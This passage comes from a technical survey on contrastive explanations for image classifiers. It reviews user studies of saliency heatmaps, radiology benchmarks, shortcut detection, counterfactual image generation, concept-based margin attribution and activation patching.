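| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

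Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant gains over no maps on the huskies and wolves, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so on the leaves, but no method helped on the foxes. The control maps gave no comparable gain on any problem, so the benefit on the first two problems came from information about the network.

Colin and colleagues investigated why the maps failed on the foxes. The usefulness of the maps correlated strongly with how different the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Snow and grass look different, so knowing where to look is nearly enough. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still has to work out which property of the ears matters. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict which maps helped people either, and if anything the methods with better scores were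 less useful.

That explanation is plausible, but three problems are weak evidence for a correlation, and they differ in other ways too. The missing foil could also be responsible. If the maps explained only the logit of the winning class, they may have highlighted evidence that both foxes share, like the husky's coat in the earlier example.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one group ordinary heatmaps and another group maps of the difference between the classifier's scores for the two foxes. If the second group predicted the classifier better, the ordinary maps were missing the comparison with the alternative class. Otherwise, showing people which parts of the image matter is probably not enough. Elisha and colleagues' metrics for contrastive maps can't settle this, because they don't measure whether people predict the classifier better.

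### Choosing a model and predicting its changes

Developers have to make other kinds of prediction. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave two tasks to 43 people with some experience of machine learning. In the first, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had been trained on correct labels, while the other had been trained on mislabeled pictures and acted as a car detector. After seeing 32 examples, participants judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images. In the second task, they predicted whether blurring a large patch of an image would change a network's answer.

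Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, and others saw "oracle" maps, which Im and colleagues generated by simple rules to point toward the right answer. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated which network was right. Some groups saw maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the test images.

| Maps | Choosing a network (% correct) | Effect of blurring (% correct) |
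|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6 | 68.1 |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. With about six people per group, each average is uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size and doesn't show that heatmaps are useless. It is more telling that people who had the oracle maps throughout still chose the wrong network about a quarter of the time. The maps contained the information, but people had to work out how to read them, and their written answers show that they read them in very different ways.

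Maps may also have distracted people from simple patterns. For example, blurring didn't change the answer when the network had found no train or bus. The groups were small, but 83.3 percent of people without maps described this pattern, compared with 12.5 percent of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports a better result on a similar task. People with LIME explanations were right 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.6 percent without explanations and 41.4 percent with SHAP, with 20 people in each group. According to Im and colleagues, the task was a synthetic problem with two variables. Two numbers can describe such a model far better than a heatmap can describe an image classifier.

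### Believing wrong predictions

People might also use heatmaps to catch a classifier's mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 Mechanical Turk participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a photograph and a heatmap for the network's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird photographs, they accepted 72.4 percent of correct predictions and 67.2 percent of wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

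Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. People clearly couldn't use the maps to catch most errors. But no group judged the predictions without maps, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the maps caused the trust. People may just assume that a classifier is right. In the experiment with cats and horses, participants overall expected the network to be right 67.3 percent of the time, but it was right on only 42.9 percent of the images.

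In a second task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different class. They tried to pick the correct class and also the class that the network had chosen. Guessing would give 25 percent. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

| Photographs and question | Network right (%) | Network wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, which class is correct? | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| Birds, which did the network choose? | 69.2 | 53.6 |
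| ImageNet, which class is correct? | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet, which did the network choose? | 48.0 | 35.6 |

The maps carried some information about which class the network had chosen, especially for birds. But when the network was wrong, they did little to help people find the right answer. Of the tasks in these studies, this one comes closest to a contrastive explanation, but each map still concerned only one class, and viewers had to compare the maps by eye.

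*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which can vary greatly from person to person. This objection mostly concerns models that compare images with stored examples, and it is weaker when people only choose among four heatmaps.

The participants still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percent more accurate before they would switch to it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 percent more accurate in a high-risk one.

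### Agreement with radiologists

In medicine, researchers often judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the region an expert would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to establish the correct region, and a separate group outlined it again to show how well people agree. A program turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the values above a threshold.

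The main measure was intersection over union, which divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. A second measure, the hit rate, is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the correct outline.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network did best overall, but its average overlap was about a quarter below that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 percent. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists when a finding was small, had a complicated shape or appeared in several places. It did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where its overlap was 56.1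 percent higher. These comparisons include only findings that the network had correctly detected.

The benchmark measures plausibility (agreement with what an expert expects) more than faithfulness to the network. If a network detected pneumonia from a printed label in the corner of the film, a faithful map would highlight the label and would not overlap the radiologist's outline. A program that outlined the diseased tissue without using the network would get an excellent score but explain nothing about the network. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor score could come from either the network or the heatmap method.

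Even if a network is accurate and its heatmap is faithful, the heatmap may not match a radiologist's outline. The network was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But the average IoU between its heatmaps and the radiologists' outlines of these devices was only 0.163. The network may need only a short piece of a tube to detect it, whereas a radiologist outlines the whole tube.

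Developers still report plausibility as evidence for their models. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the score doesn't measure whether a clinician would notice a mistake.

A heatmap could help a doctor reach a diagnosis even if the doctor learns little about the network. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with Grad-CAM maps and read the scans about 25 percent faster. But the radiologists read each scan without the map first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing it a second time. A fairer test would vary the order or give the maps to different radiologists.

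### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

Heatmaps have succeeded most clearly at exposing shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on a shortcut. In their 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to answer "wolf" for images with snow or a light background.

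They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, labeled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labeled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME maps of the same ten images:

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
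|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The earlier experiment had no control group, so a second look at the pictures might have helped even without maps. The later experiment by Colin and colleagues largely removes this doubt. It used separate groups and a similar biased classifier, and several kinds of map still helped.

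In the second case, the shortcut was accidental. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, examines networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Developers had typically taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way on two such collections. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.99 on new images from the collection used for training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other collection.

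The heatmaps came from expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the sources.

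DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the markers affected the output by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to about even. For the positive one, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, the effect was rarely as large. This control matters because some heatmap methods highlight sharp edges, such as those of letters, whatever the network does.

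Location was informative in both cases because the shortcut was in a different part of the image from any legitimate evidence. If a classifier uses the letters at the edge of an X-ray, it hardly matters whether it responds to their shape or their brightness, since neither is related to disease. The alternative output was also clear, because the COVID-19 prediction was either yes or no.

The researchers also knew to look for shortcuts, because they suspected from how developers had assembled the data that the networks would rely on them (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

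### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations still work without such a suspicion. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images made the network predict the associated class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if the figure was below 10 percent.

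They compared the two kinds of network in three situations, using the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation:

- **The user knows the signal.** On images that contained it, the maps could reveal a visible signal such as the tag, but they were less effective for the blur.
- **The user doesn't know the signal.** On images without it, the maps of the faulty network did not reliably differ from those of the normal one.
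- **The network doesn't use the signal.** The maps could still highlight it, so a user could wrongly conclude that a normal network relied on the tag.

The second result follows partly from how heatmaps work. A heatmap can't highlight a tag in an image that has none, so a user who never examines a tagged X-ray won't see a tag highlighted.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier after seeing its predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, or scores for how much the network depends on a named concept. Only the concept scores helped people detect faulty classifiers, and only when the spurious signal was visible and people had been warned that such signals were possible. The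 study tested no heatmap method other than SmoothGrad, and its recommendation ratings are a less direct measure than that of Ribeiro and colleagues, who asked people to name the fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect them. Like the three comparisons above, it contrasts explanations from networks that do and do not rely on the signal. A person inspecting a single network usually has no copy that doesn't rely on the signal to compare it with.

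When someone already suspects that a classifier relies on a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing images that contain the signal and computing the heatmap for the class it accompanied in training. For example, if hospital tags appeared only on X-rays of young children, the user would take a tagged X-ray and compute the heatmap for that age group's score.

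## Analyses that go beyond location: altered images, concepts and interventions inside the network

A heatmap of the margin between "husky" and "wolf" shows which parts of a photograph favored one class over the other. It does not show which property of those parts mattered or how the network turned that property into a higher score. To find out, a researcher has to change something in the photograph or inside the network and run the classifier again.

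### One decision, step by step

The classifier labeled the earlier photograph "husky" by a margin of 0.3 over "wolf", and the photograph shows a coat, eyes and snow. The new numbers here are invented, like the earlier ones.

1. Name the foil. The user expected "wolf", so the question is why the classifier chose "husky" rather than "wolf".
2. Attribute the margin. The coat contributes 0, the eyes 0.8 and the snow −0.5.
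3. Change the highlighted region and measure the margin. Covering the eyes lowers the margin from 0.3 to −0.5, and the answer becomes "wolf".
4. Identify the property. Painting the pale eyes brown, without changing their shape, lowers the margin to −0.4. Erasing only the dark rims around them lowers it to 0.2. Most of the effect therefore comes from the color.
5. Trace the internal computation. One unit in the network is active for pale eyes and silent for brown ones. Restoring its activity while the network processes the brown-eyed picture raises the margin from −0.4 to 0.2.
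6. Check the account on new images. If eye color matters in general, brown eyes should lower the margin in other husky photographs, and pale eyes should raise it in photographs of wolves.

The answer is then that the classifier chose "husky" over "wolf" because the pale eyes outweighed the snow. If the last check fails, the answer may still be right for this one photograph.

Some questions take fewer steps to answer. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters at the edge of two X-rays, and the output changed. They did not need to ask whether the network responded to the letters' shape or brightness, because neither should affect the output.

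The fourth step is the hardest to do by hand because someone has to guess which property to change. Counterfactual images are an attempt to automate this step. A counterfactual image is a version of the input that has been altered, ideally as little as possible, so that the classifier assigns it to the foil.

### Swapping in parts of another image

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took the changes from a real picture of the foil. Their method starts with the image to be explained, $I$, and a second image, $I'$, that the network assigns to the foil. It cuts the network in two at the last convolutional layer, whose feature map $F$ is a grid of cells, and replaces some cells of the first image with cells of the second:

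$$F^* = (1 - a) \circ F(I) + a \circ P F(I')$$

Here $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and $P$ determines which cell of the second image goes where. The goal is to change the label with as few replacements as possible. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method works greedily:

1. Try every single swap. On a 7 by 7 grid, this means 49 × 49 = 2,401 possibilities.
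2. Run the upper part of the network on each result, and keep the swap that gives the foil the highest log-probability.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until the foil's score exceeds the original class's score.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the label changed after an average of 5.3 swaps when the foil was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. For handwritten digits, the label changed after an average of 2.67 swaps on a 4 by 4 grid.

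The choice of foil affects the result. When Goyal and colleagues used different photographs of the same foil species, the first swap replaced the same cell of the original bird image 78 percent of the time. When they used different foil species, this fell to 42 percent. An ordinary heatmap for the predicted class would have been the same every time.

But some swaps don't make sense as comparisons. The replaced and replacing cells showed the same body part only 20 percent of the time, and in one case the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by requiring both regions to show the same part. The search also ranks swaps by the foil's log-probability, which can rise because a third species loses support. Ranking them by the margin would fit the question better.

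Goyal and colleagues tested whether counterfactual explanations could teach people to tell two bird species apart. Twenty-six graduate students saw feedback after each mistake in training and then classified new birds without help. They were right 78.8 percent of the time when the feedback included counterfactual explanations, 74.3 percent when it included Grad-CAM maps and 71.1 percent when it included no explanation. The advantage over Grad-CAM reached only a 51 percent confidence level, which is hardly evidence of a difference. The task also measured what people learned about birds, which may differ from what they learned about the network.

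### What is missing from the picture

A label sometimes depends on what is absent from the input. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever. These symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and a doctor diagnoses flu because the patient has no chills and coughs up no sputum. Dhurandhar and colleagues call such absences pertinent negatives. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to get the same label.

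To find a pertinent negative for an image $x$ with label $a$, their contrastive explanations method looks for an addition $\delta$ that minimizes:

$$c \, \max\Big( S_a(x + \delta) - \max_{s \ne a} S_s(x + \delta), \; -\kappa \Big) + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \, \lVert x + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x + \delta) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the margin over the strongest rival, and it stops falling once the rival leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary digits. It rebuilds strange images badly, so the term penalizes additions that don't look like handwriting.

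The method adds a short horizontal line to the top of one handwritten 3, which turns it into a 5. The explanation is that the digit is a 3 partly because that line is missing. A heatmap of the 3 can color the empty space where the line would go, but it can't show that what's missing there is a line.

The user doesn't choose the foil, because the method uses whichever rival class is easiest to reach. Replacing the inner maximum with the score of a named class would fix this. Deciding what counts as an addition is also difficult. On MNIST, black means no ink, but for color photographs Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as "no signal", which is as arbitrary as a black baseline.

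Every pertinent negative they tested changed the label, as expected, because the method returns only additions that do so. They also asked experts to judge explanations of 45 risk ratings for invoices, which tests whether the explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the classifier. The experts accepted 90.3 percent of the pertinent positives and 88.2 percent of the explanations from LRP, a difference of about one invoice.

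### Changes that only fool the classifier

Without something like the autoencoder, the smallest change that flips a label is often a faint pattern of noise, known as an adversarial change. A rough calculation shows why. If each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction favors the foil, the margin falls by about:

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial M_{ab}}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

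Suppose an image has 150,000 values between 0 and 1, and the average derivative has a size of 0.001. Changing every value by 0.01, too little for most people to notice, lowers the margin by 1.5. This can easily change "husky" to "wolf", even though each pixel has little effect on its own.

Such a change shows something true about the classifier, but it doesn't help a person who wants to know which visible property separates the two classes. It can also mislead them if the altered picture contains a visible change that had no effect.

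One remedy is to use a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. *Back to the Feature* (2025) notes that attacks on these robust classifiers produce meaningful changes to the image. But most classifiers in use are not robust, and explaining a robust substitute doesn't explain the original.

Most recent methods rely instead on a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) introduced a method called ACE, whose search begins as an ordinary adversarial attack. At each step, ACE adds noise to the altered image and then cleans it with the diffusion model. This removes fine adversarial patterns but preserves changes that look like part of a normal photograph. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains that ACE then keeps only the areas that changed most and smooths their borders.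 In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use an attribution method to prune the attack before applying the diffusion model.

A realistic picture can still be adversarial. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested for this by training a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights. If an edit exploits a quirk of the original weights, it probably won't change the second network's answer. These are the percentages of successful edits that also worked on the second network:

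| Classifier's task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 92.6 |
| Blond hair | 80.4 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 97.8 |
| Smiling, with a misleading copyright tag | 55.9 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 100.0 |
| Malignant tissue, with a misleading hospital | 29.2 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 100.0 |

DiME steers a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, and FastDiME is a faster version. The training data for the last two rows contained a shortcut. DiME and FastDiME did worst on the copyright tag and ACE did worst on the tissue images, although exposing shortcuts is one of the main reasons to make counterfactual images.

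SCE, the method that Bender and colleagues propose, follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier but stops only when the real classifier's output changes. The test may favor SCE because it checks the edits with another imitation of the classifier. On the tissue images, only 53 percent of SCE's attempts produced an edit that changed the label.

An experiment that removed one component at a time is more informative about what prevents adversarial edits. The task was to classify pictures of squares. Without the diffusion model, the share of edits that worked on the second network fell from 96.1 to 41.4 percent. Without the smoothing, the search almost never changed the label.

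SCE also prevents a second edit from repeating the first. For the blond-hair classifier, one edit darkened the hair and another changed features associated with men and women. A single counterfactual would have shown only one of these two influences.

### Limiting where the image can change

An unrestricted edit often changes too much of an image to explain the classifier's choice. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. The method had changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption.

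Their own method, RCSB, starts from a heatmap. It adds up the absolute integrated gradients in small square cells, selects the cells with the highest totals, and lets a generator repaint only those cells while the classifier's gradient steers it toward the foil. Everything outside them stays the same. Sobieski and colleagues also tried regions that outlined the animal and irregular shapes that they matched with photographs at random. These are the percentages of photographs for which the label changed to the foil:

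| Region that could change | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attributions, 10% of the image | 94.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Random shape, 10–20% of the image | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |

Sobieski and colleagues present the last row as a sign of versatility, but this result also limits what a counterfactual image can explain. If repainting a random part of the picture nearly always changes the answer, then changing the answer by repainting a particular region is weak evidence that the original decision depended on that region. For example, a generator could paint wolf fur over the snow and make the classifier answer "wolf" even if the classifier had ignored the snow in the original image.

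The region constraint establishes that something inside the region caused the change in the answer, but the viewer still has to work out what. In one photograph, lemons became more orange and the classifier answered "orange", so color is the obvious candidate. In another, repainting either a cat's paws or its snout with a tiger's markings was enough to make the classifier answer "tiger", so neither change was necessary.

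Current methods are much faster. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made 1,000 counterfactual face images in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as the best recent competitor. It recomputes a heatmap as it goes, allows changes only in and around the brightest area, and stops when the foil reaches a chosen probability. The heatmap is SmoothGrad for the foil's logit alone, so it can highlight features that affect both classes equally. This matters little for FiRe's tests, which were all two-way choices such as smiling or not, but a margin map would be safer for a classifier with many classes.

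*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a generated image may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier. If nearly all the wolves in the generator's training pictures had yellow eyes, an edit toward "wolf" might include yellow eyes that the classifier never used. Undoing each visible change separately and remeasuring the margin would show which ones affected it.

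### Dividing the margin among concepts

A counterfactual image shows one possible change but doesn't measure how much each property contributed to the original decision. Contrastive concept importance (CCI), which Visser and colleagues introduced in July 2026, assigns a share of the margin to each of several visual patterns.

The method first needs a list of patterns. It runs many images or crops of one class through the network and records the activity $A$ of the layer just before the classifier's output. It then approximates $A$ as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

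$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activity, called a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. People interpret a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. Visser and colleagues used ten concepts per class.

For a new image with concept amounts $u$, CCI applies integrated gradients to the margin, starting from a baseline with no concepts:

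$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat M_{ab}(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $\hat M_{ab}$ is the margin that the network computes from the approximated activity. If only a linear layer follows, the integral is unnecessary, and the contribution is the amount of the concept times the difference in how strongly it feeds the two logits.

Each score is the sum of two parts. One is the concept's effect on the fact's logit, and the other is its effect on the foil's logit with the sign reversed. An invented example for "beagle" against "English foxhound" shows why the split is useful:

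| Type of effect | Effect on beagle logit | Effect on foxhound logit | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| One-sided | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Directly contrastive | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

An explanation of the beagle logit would rank the shared concept first, although that concept contributes least to the choice. In the real network, one concept from the beagle images strongly favored "English foxhound". Another was important for "beagle" overall but mattered much less in this comparison.

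To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed concepts from the network's activity and measured the margin. If $\hat w$ is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from the activity $h$ gives:

$$h' = h - \langle h, \hat w \rangle \, \hat w$$

They tested 202 pairs of ImageNet classes on one ResNet-50, removing the two highest-ranked concepts each time. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. CCI also outperformed a ranking by ordinary importance, especially for concepts that favored the foil. A single-class explanation should do worst on these concepts, since it treats evidence for both classes as evidence for its own.

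Removing one concept usually removes part of others too, because concepts have no negative entries and so two of them are at right angles only if they share no units. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the other concepts.

In another test, they chose foils that were less and less similar to 12 target classes and compared two effects of removing the top two concepts. One was the change in the margin between the two classes, $\Delta_{\text{pair}}$, and the other was the change in a broader comparison, such as dogs against everything else, $\Delta_{\text{group}}$:

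$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{pair}}}{\Delta_{\text{pair}} + \Delta_{\text{group}}}$$

Specificity was low for "beagle" and "English foxhound" when the broader comparison was about dogs, so the concepts that most affected the choice also affected how strongly the network scored the picture as doglike. Specificity tended to rise as the foil became less similar to the target. Part of this rise is due to the arithmetic, because a less similar foil shares less evidence with the target, so less of the effect cancels.

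Visser and colleagues caution that the approximation loses information, so the ranking and signs of the scores are more reliable than their exact sizes. The concepts came only from images of the target class, so a feature that is common in foxhounds but rare in beagles may not appear among the ten, even if its absence is the reason for the answer. Since the method works just before the output, it doesn't explain how the network computed the concepts.

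### Finding a shortcut with concepts

Concepts and counterfactual images can be combined. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a method called DiDAE, which changes one concept at a time in a network's internal summary of an image and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a picture. If $z$ is the summary and $v_k$ is the direction of concept $k$, the edit is:

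$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

The size of the edit, $\delta_k$, stays within the range found in real images. The researchers run the actual classifier on the edited image and count the edit only if both the classifier's output and the intended concept change. The ranking of concepts therefore depends on the decision, not on how often a concept appears. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) likewise lets users switch concepts on and off.

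In one demonstration, the classifier had to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. "Trains" was the dominant concept in the photographs, out of 6,144 available, but it doesn't help because both classes are trains. Ranking the concepts by how much editing each one changed the classifier's answers revealed two shortcuts, graffiti and railway tracks. Comparing the pictures before and after each edit also helped correct the concepts' automatic names. "Tracks" meant a central view down a receding track, and editing "bin" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence.

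The researchers then retrained the classifier with edited pictures that broke the link between tracks and class. Average accuracy across cars with and without tracks rose from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, which means about a fifth fewer errors. This improvement is better evidence for their account of the shortcut than a convincing picture would be, because a wrong account would probably not have led to a successful repair. However, the concepts came from CLIP, a different network from the one the classifier is built on. With DiDAE, researchers can show that changing a CLIP concept changes the classifier's answer, but the classifier may represent the same difference in another way.

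### Activation patching

To trace the computation itself, researchers can copy activity from one run of a network into another. This is called activation patching. It needs two inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as the husky photograph with its original pale eyes and the version with brown eyes:

1. Run the network on the original and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on the altered version, but replace the activity of one unit or layer with the saved value.
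3. Let the rest of the network continue from there, and measure the margin.

The share of the lost margin that returns is:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}}$$

Suppose three units, A, B and C, feed the output, and the margin of "husky" over "wolf" is $0.6A - 0.2B + 0.1C$. With pale eyes, the units have the values 1, 2 and 1, so the margin is 0.3. With brown eyes, the values are 0, 2 and 0, so the margin is −0.4.

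| Restored in the brown-eyed run | Margin | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.4 | 0% |
| Unit A | 0.2 | 86% |
| Unit B | −0.4 | 0% |
| Unit C | −0.3 | 14% |
| Units A and C | 0.3 | 100% |

Unit B is the most active, and it affects the margin, but it has nothing to do with eye color. Most of the effect of eye color passes through unit A.

Researchers in this area usually call the margin the logit difference. As with heatmaps, measuring it instead of the husky logit leaves out effects common to both classes.

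The direction of copying can change the result. Suppose the margin were $0.7 \max(A, C) - 0.4$, so that either A or C is enough. It would again be 0.3 for pale eyes and −0.4 for brown. Restoring A in the brown-eyed run would bring the margin back to 0.3, but copying the brown-eyed value of A into the original run would leave it at 0.3, because C would still be active. The first experiment shows that A is sufficient and the second that it isn't necessary, so reporting only one would give a wrong impression.

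The swaps by Goyal and colleagues are a form of activation patching, although they described them as edits to an image. Their method copies cells of a feature map from one photograph's run into another's, and the upper layers then process the result. The two inputs are not a controlled pair, since two bird photographs differ in pose, lighting and background as well as species, and a swapped cell can carry any of these differences. The deletion test by Visser and colleagues also intervenes on activity and measures the margin, but it subtracts a concept instead of replacing it with activity from another image, so it may leave the network in a state that no photograph produces. Patching has a milder version of this problem, because the copied activity comes from a real photograph but may be combined with the other activity in a way that no photograph would produce.

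In a language model, the competing classes are possible next words. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" should reverse this. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second. If giving one component the activity it had in the first run raises the difference in the second run to 1.5, that component recovers 75 percent of the change. Evidence that the next word should be a name raises both logits, so it cancels out in the difference.

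Visser and colleagues describe related work on text, in which Jacovi and colleagues (2021) kept only the part of a model's internal activity that separates its answer from a chosen alternative. Jacovi's team then measured how that part responded to changes such as removing a highlighted phrase.

### Would these analyses pass a randomization test?

A measured change in the margin depends on the network's weights because the network computes it, but the pictures and names that accompany the measurement may not depend on them. The concepts in CCI come from the layer before the output, so replacing the output weights with random numbers would change the contributions to the margin but leave the ten concepts and their example crops exactly the same. A reader who looked only at the crops would be in the same position as someone who sees a bird's outline in a guided backpropagation map.

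Visser and colleagues compared CCI with random rankings of the concepts, but did not test it on a network with random weights. The part-based vision transformer in *Keeping Parts Honest* passed such a test, since randomizing its weights made its contrastive contributions unrelated to the originals.

The test for counterfactual images would be to repeat the edit with a randomized classifier. If the husky still turned into a convincing wolf, the generator would be producing the wolf features. Changing the label would not count as passing the test, since small changes to an image can also alter a random network's output.

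Even when an analysis passes, a person still has to choose the words that describe its result. "Pale eyes" might fit every image a researcher tried, even if the network responds to any bright spot inside a dark ring. More varied new images in the last step are more likely to expose the difference.

### Classifiers built to be interpretable

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, people should avoid this work by using models that need no separate explanation. For images, her main example is a prototype network such as ProtoPNet, the bird classifier described earlier. To classify a clay-colored sparrow, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored patches of each, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities. If $s_j$ is the similarity to prototype $j$ and $w_{cj}$ is its weight for class $c$, then:

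$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj} s_j, \qquad M_{ab} = \sum_j (w_{aj} - w_{bj}) \, s_j$$

The margin between two species is therefore an exact sum over prototypes and needs no baseline. The sum also directly explains why the classifier chose one species over the other. A head that resembles the prototypes of both sparrows adds to both scores, and the sum shows how much of its effect remains after one score is subtracted from the other.

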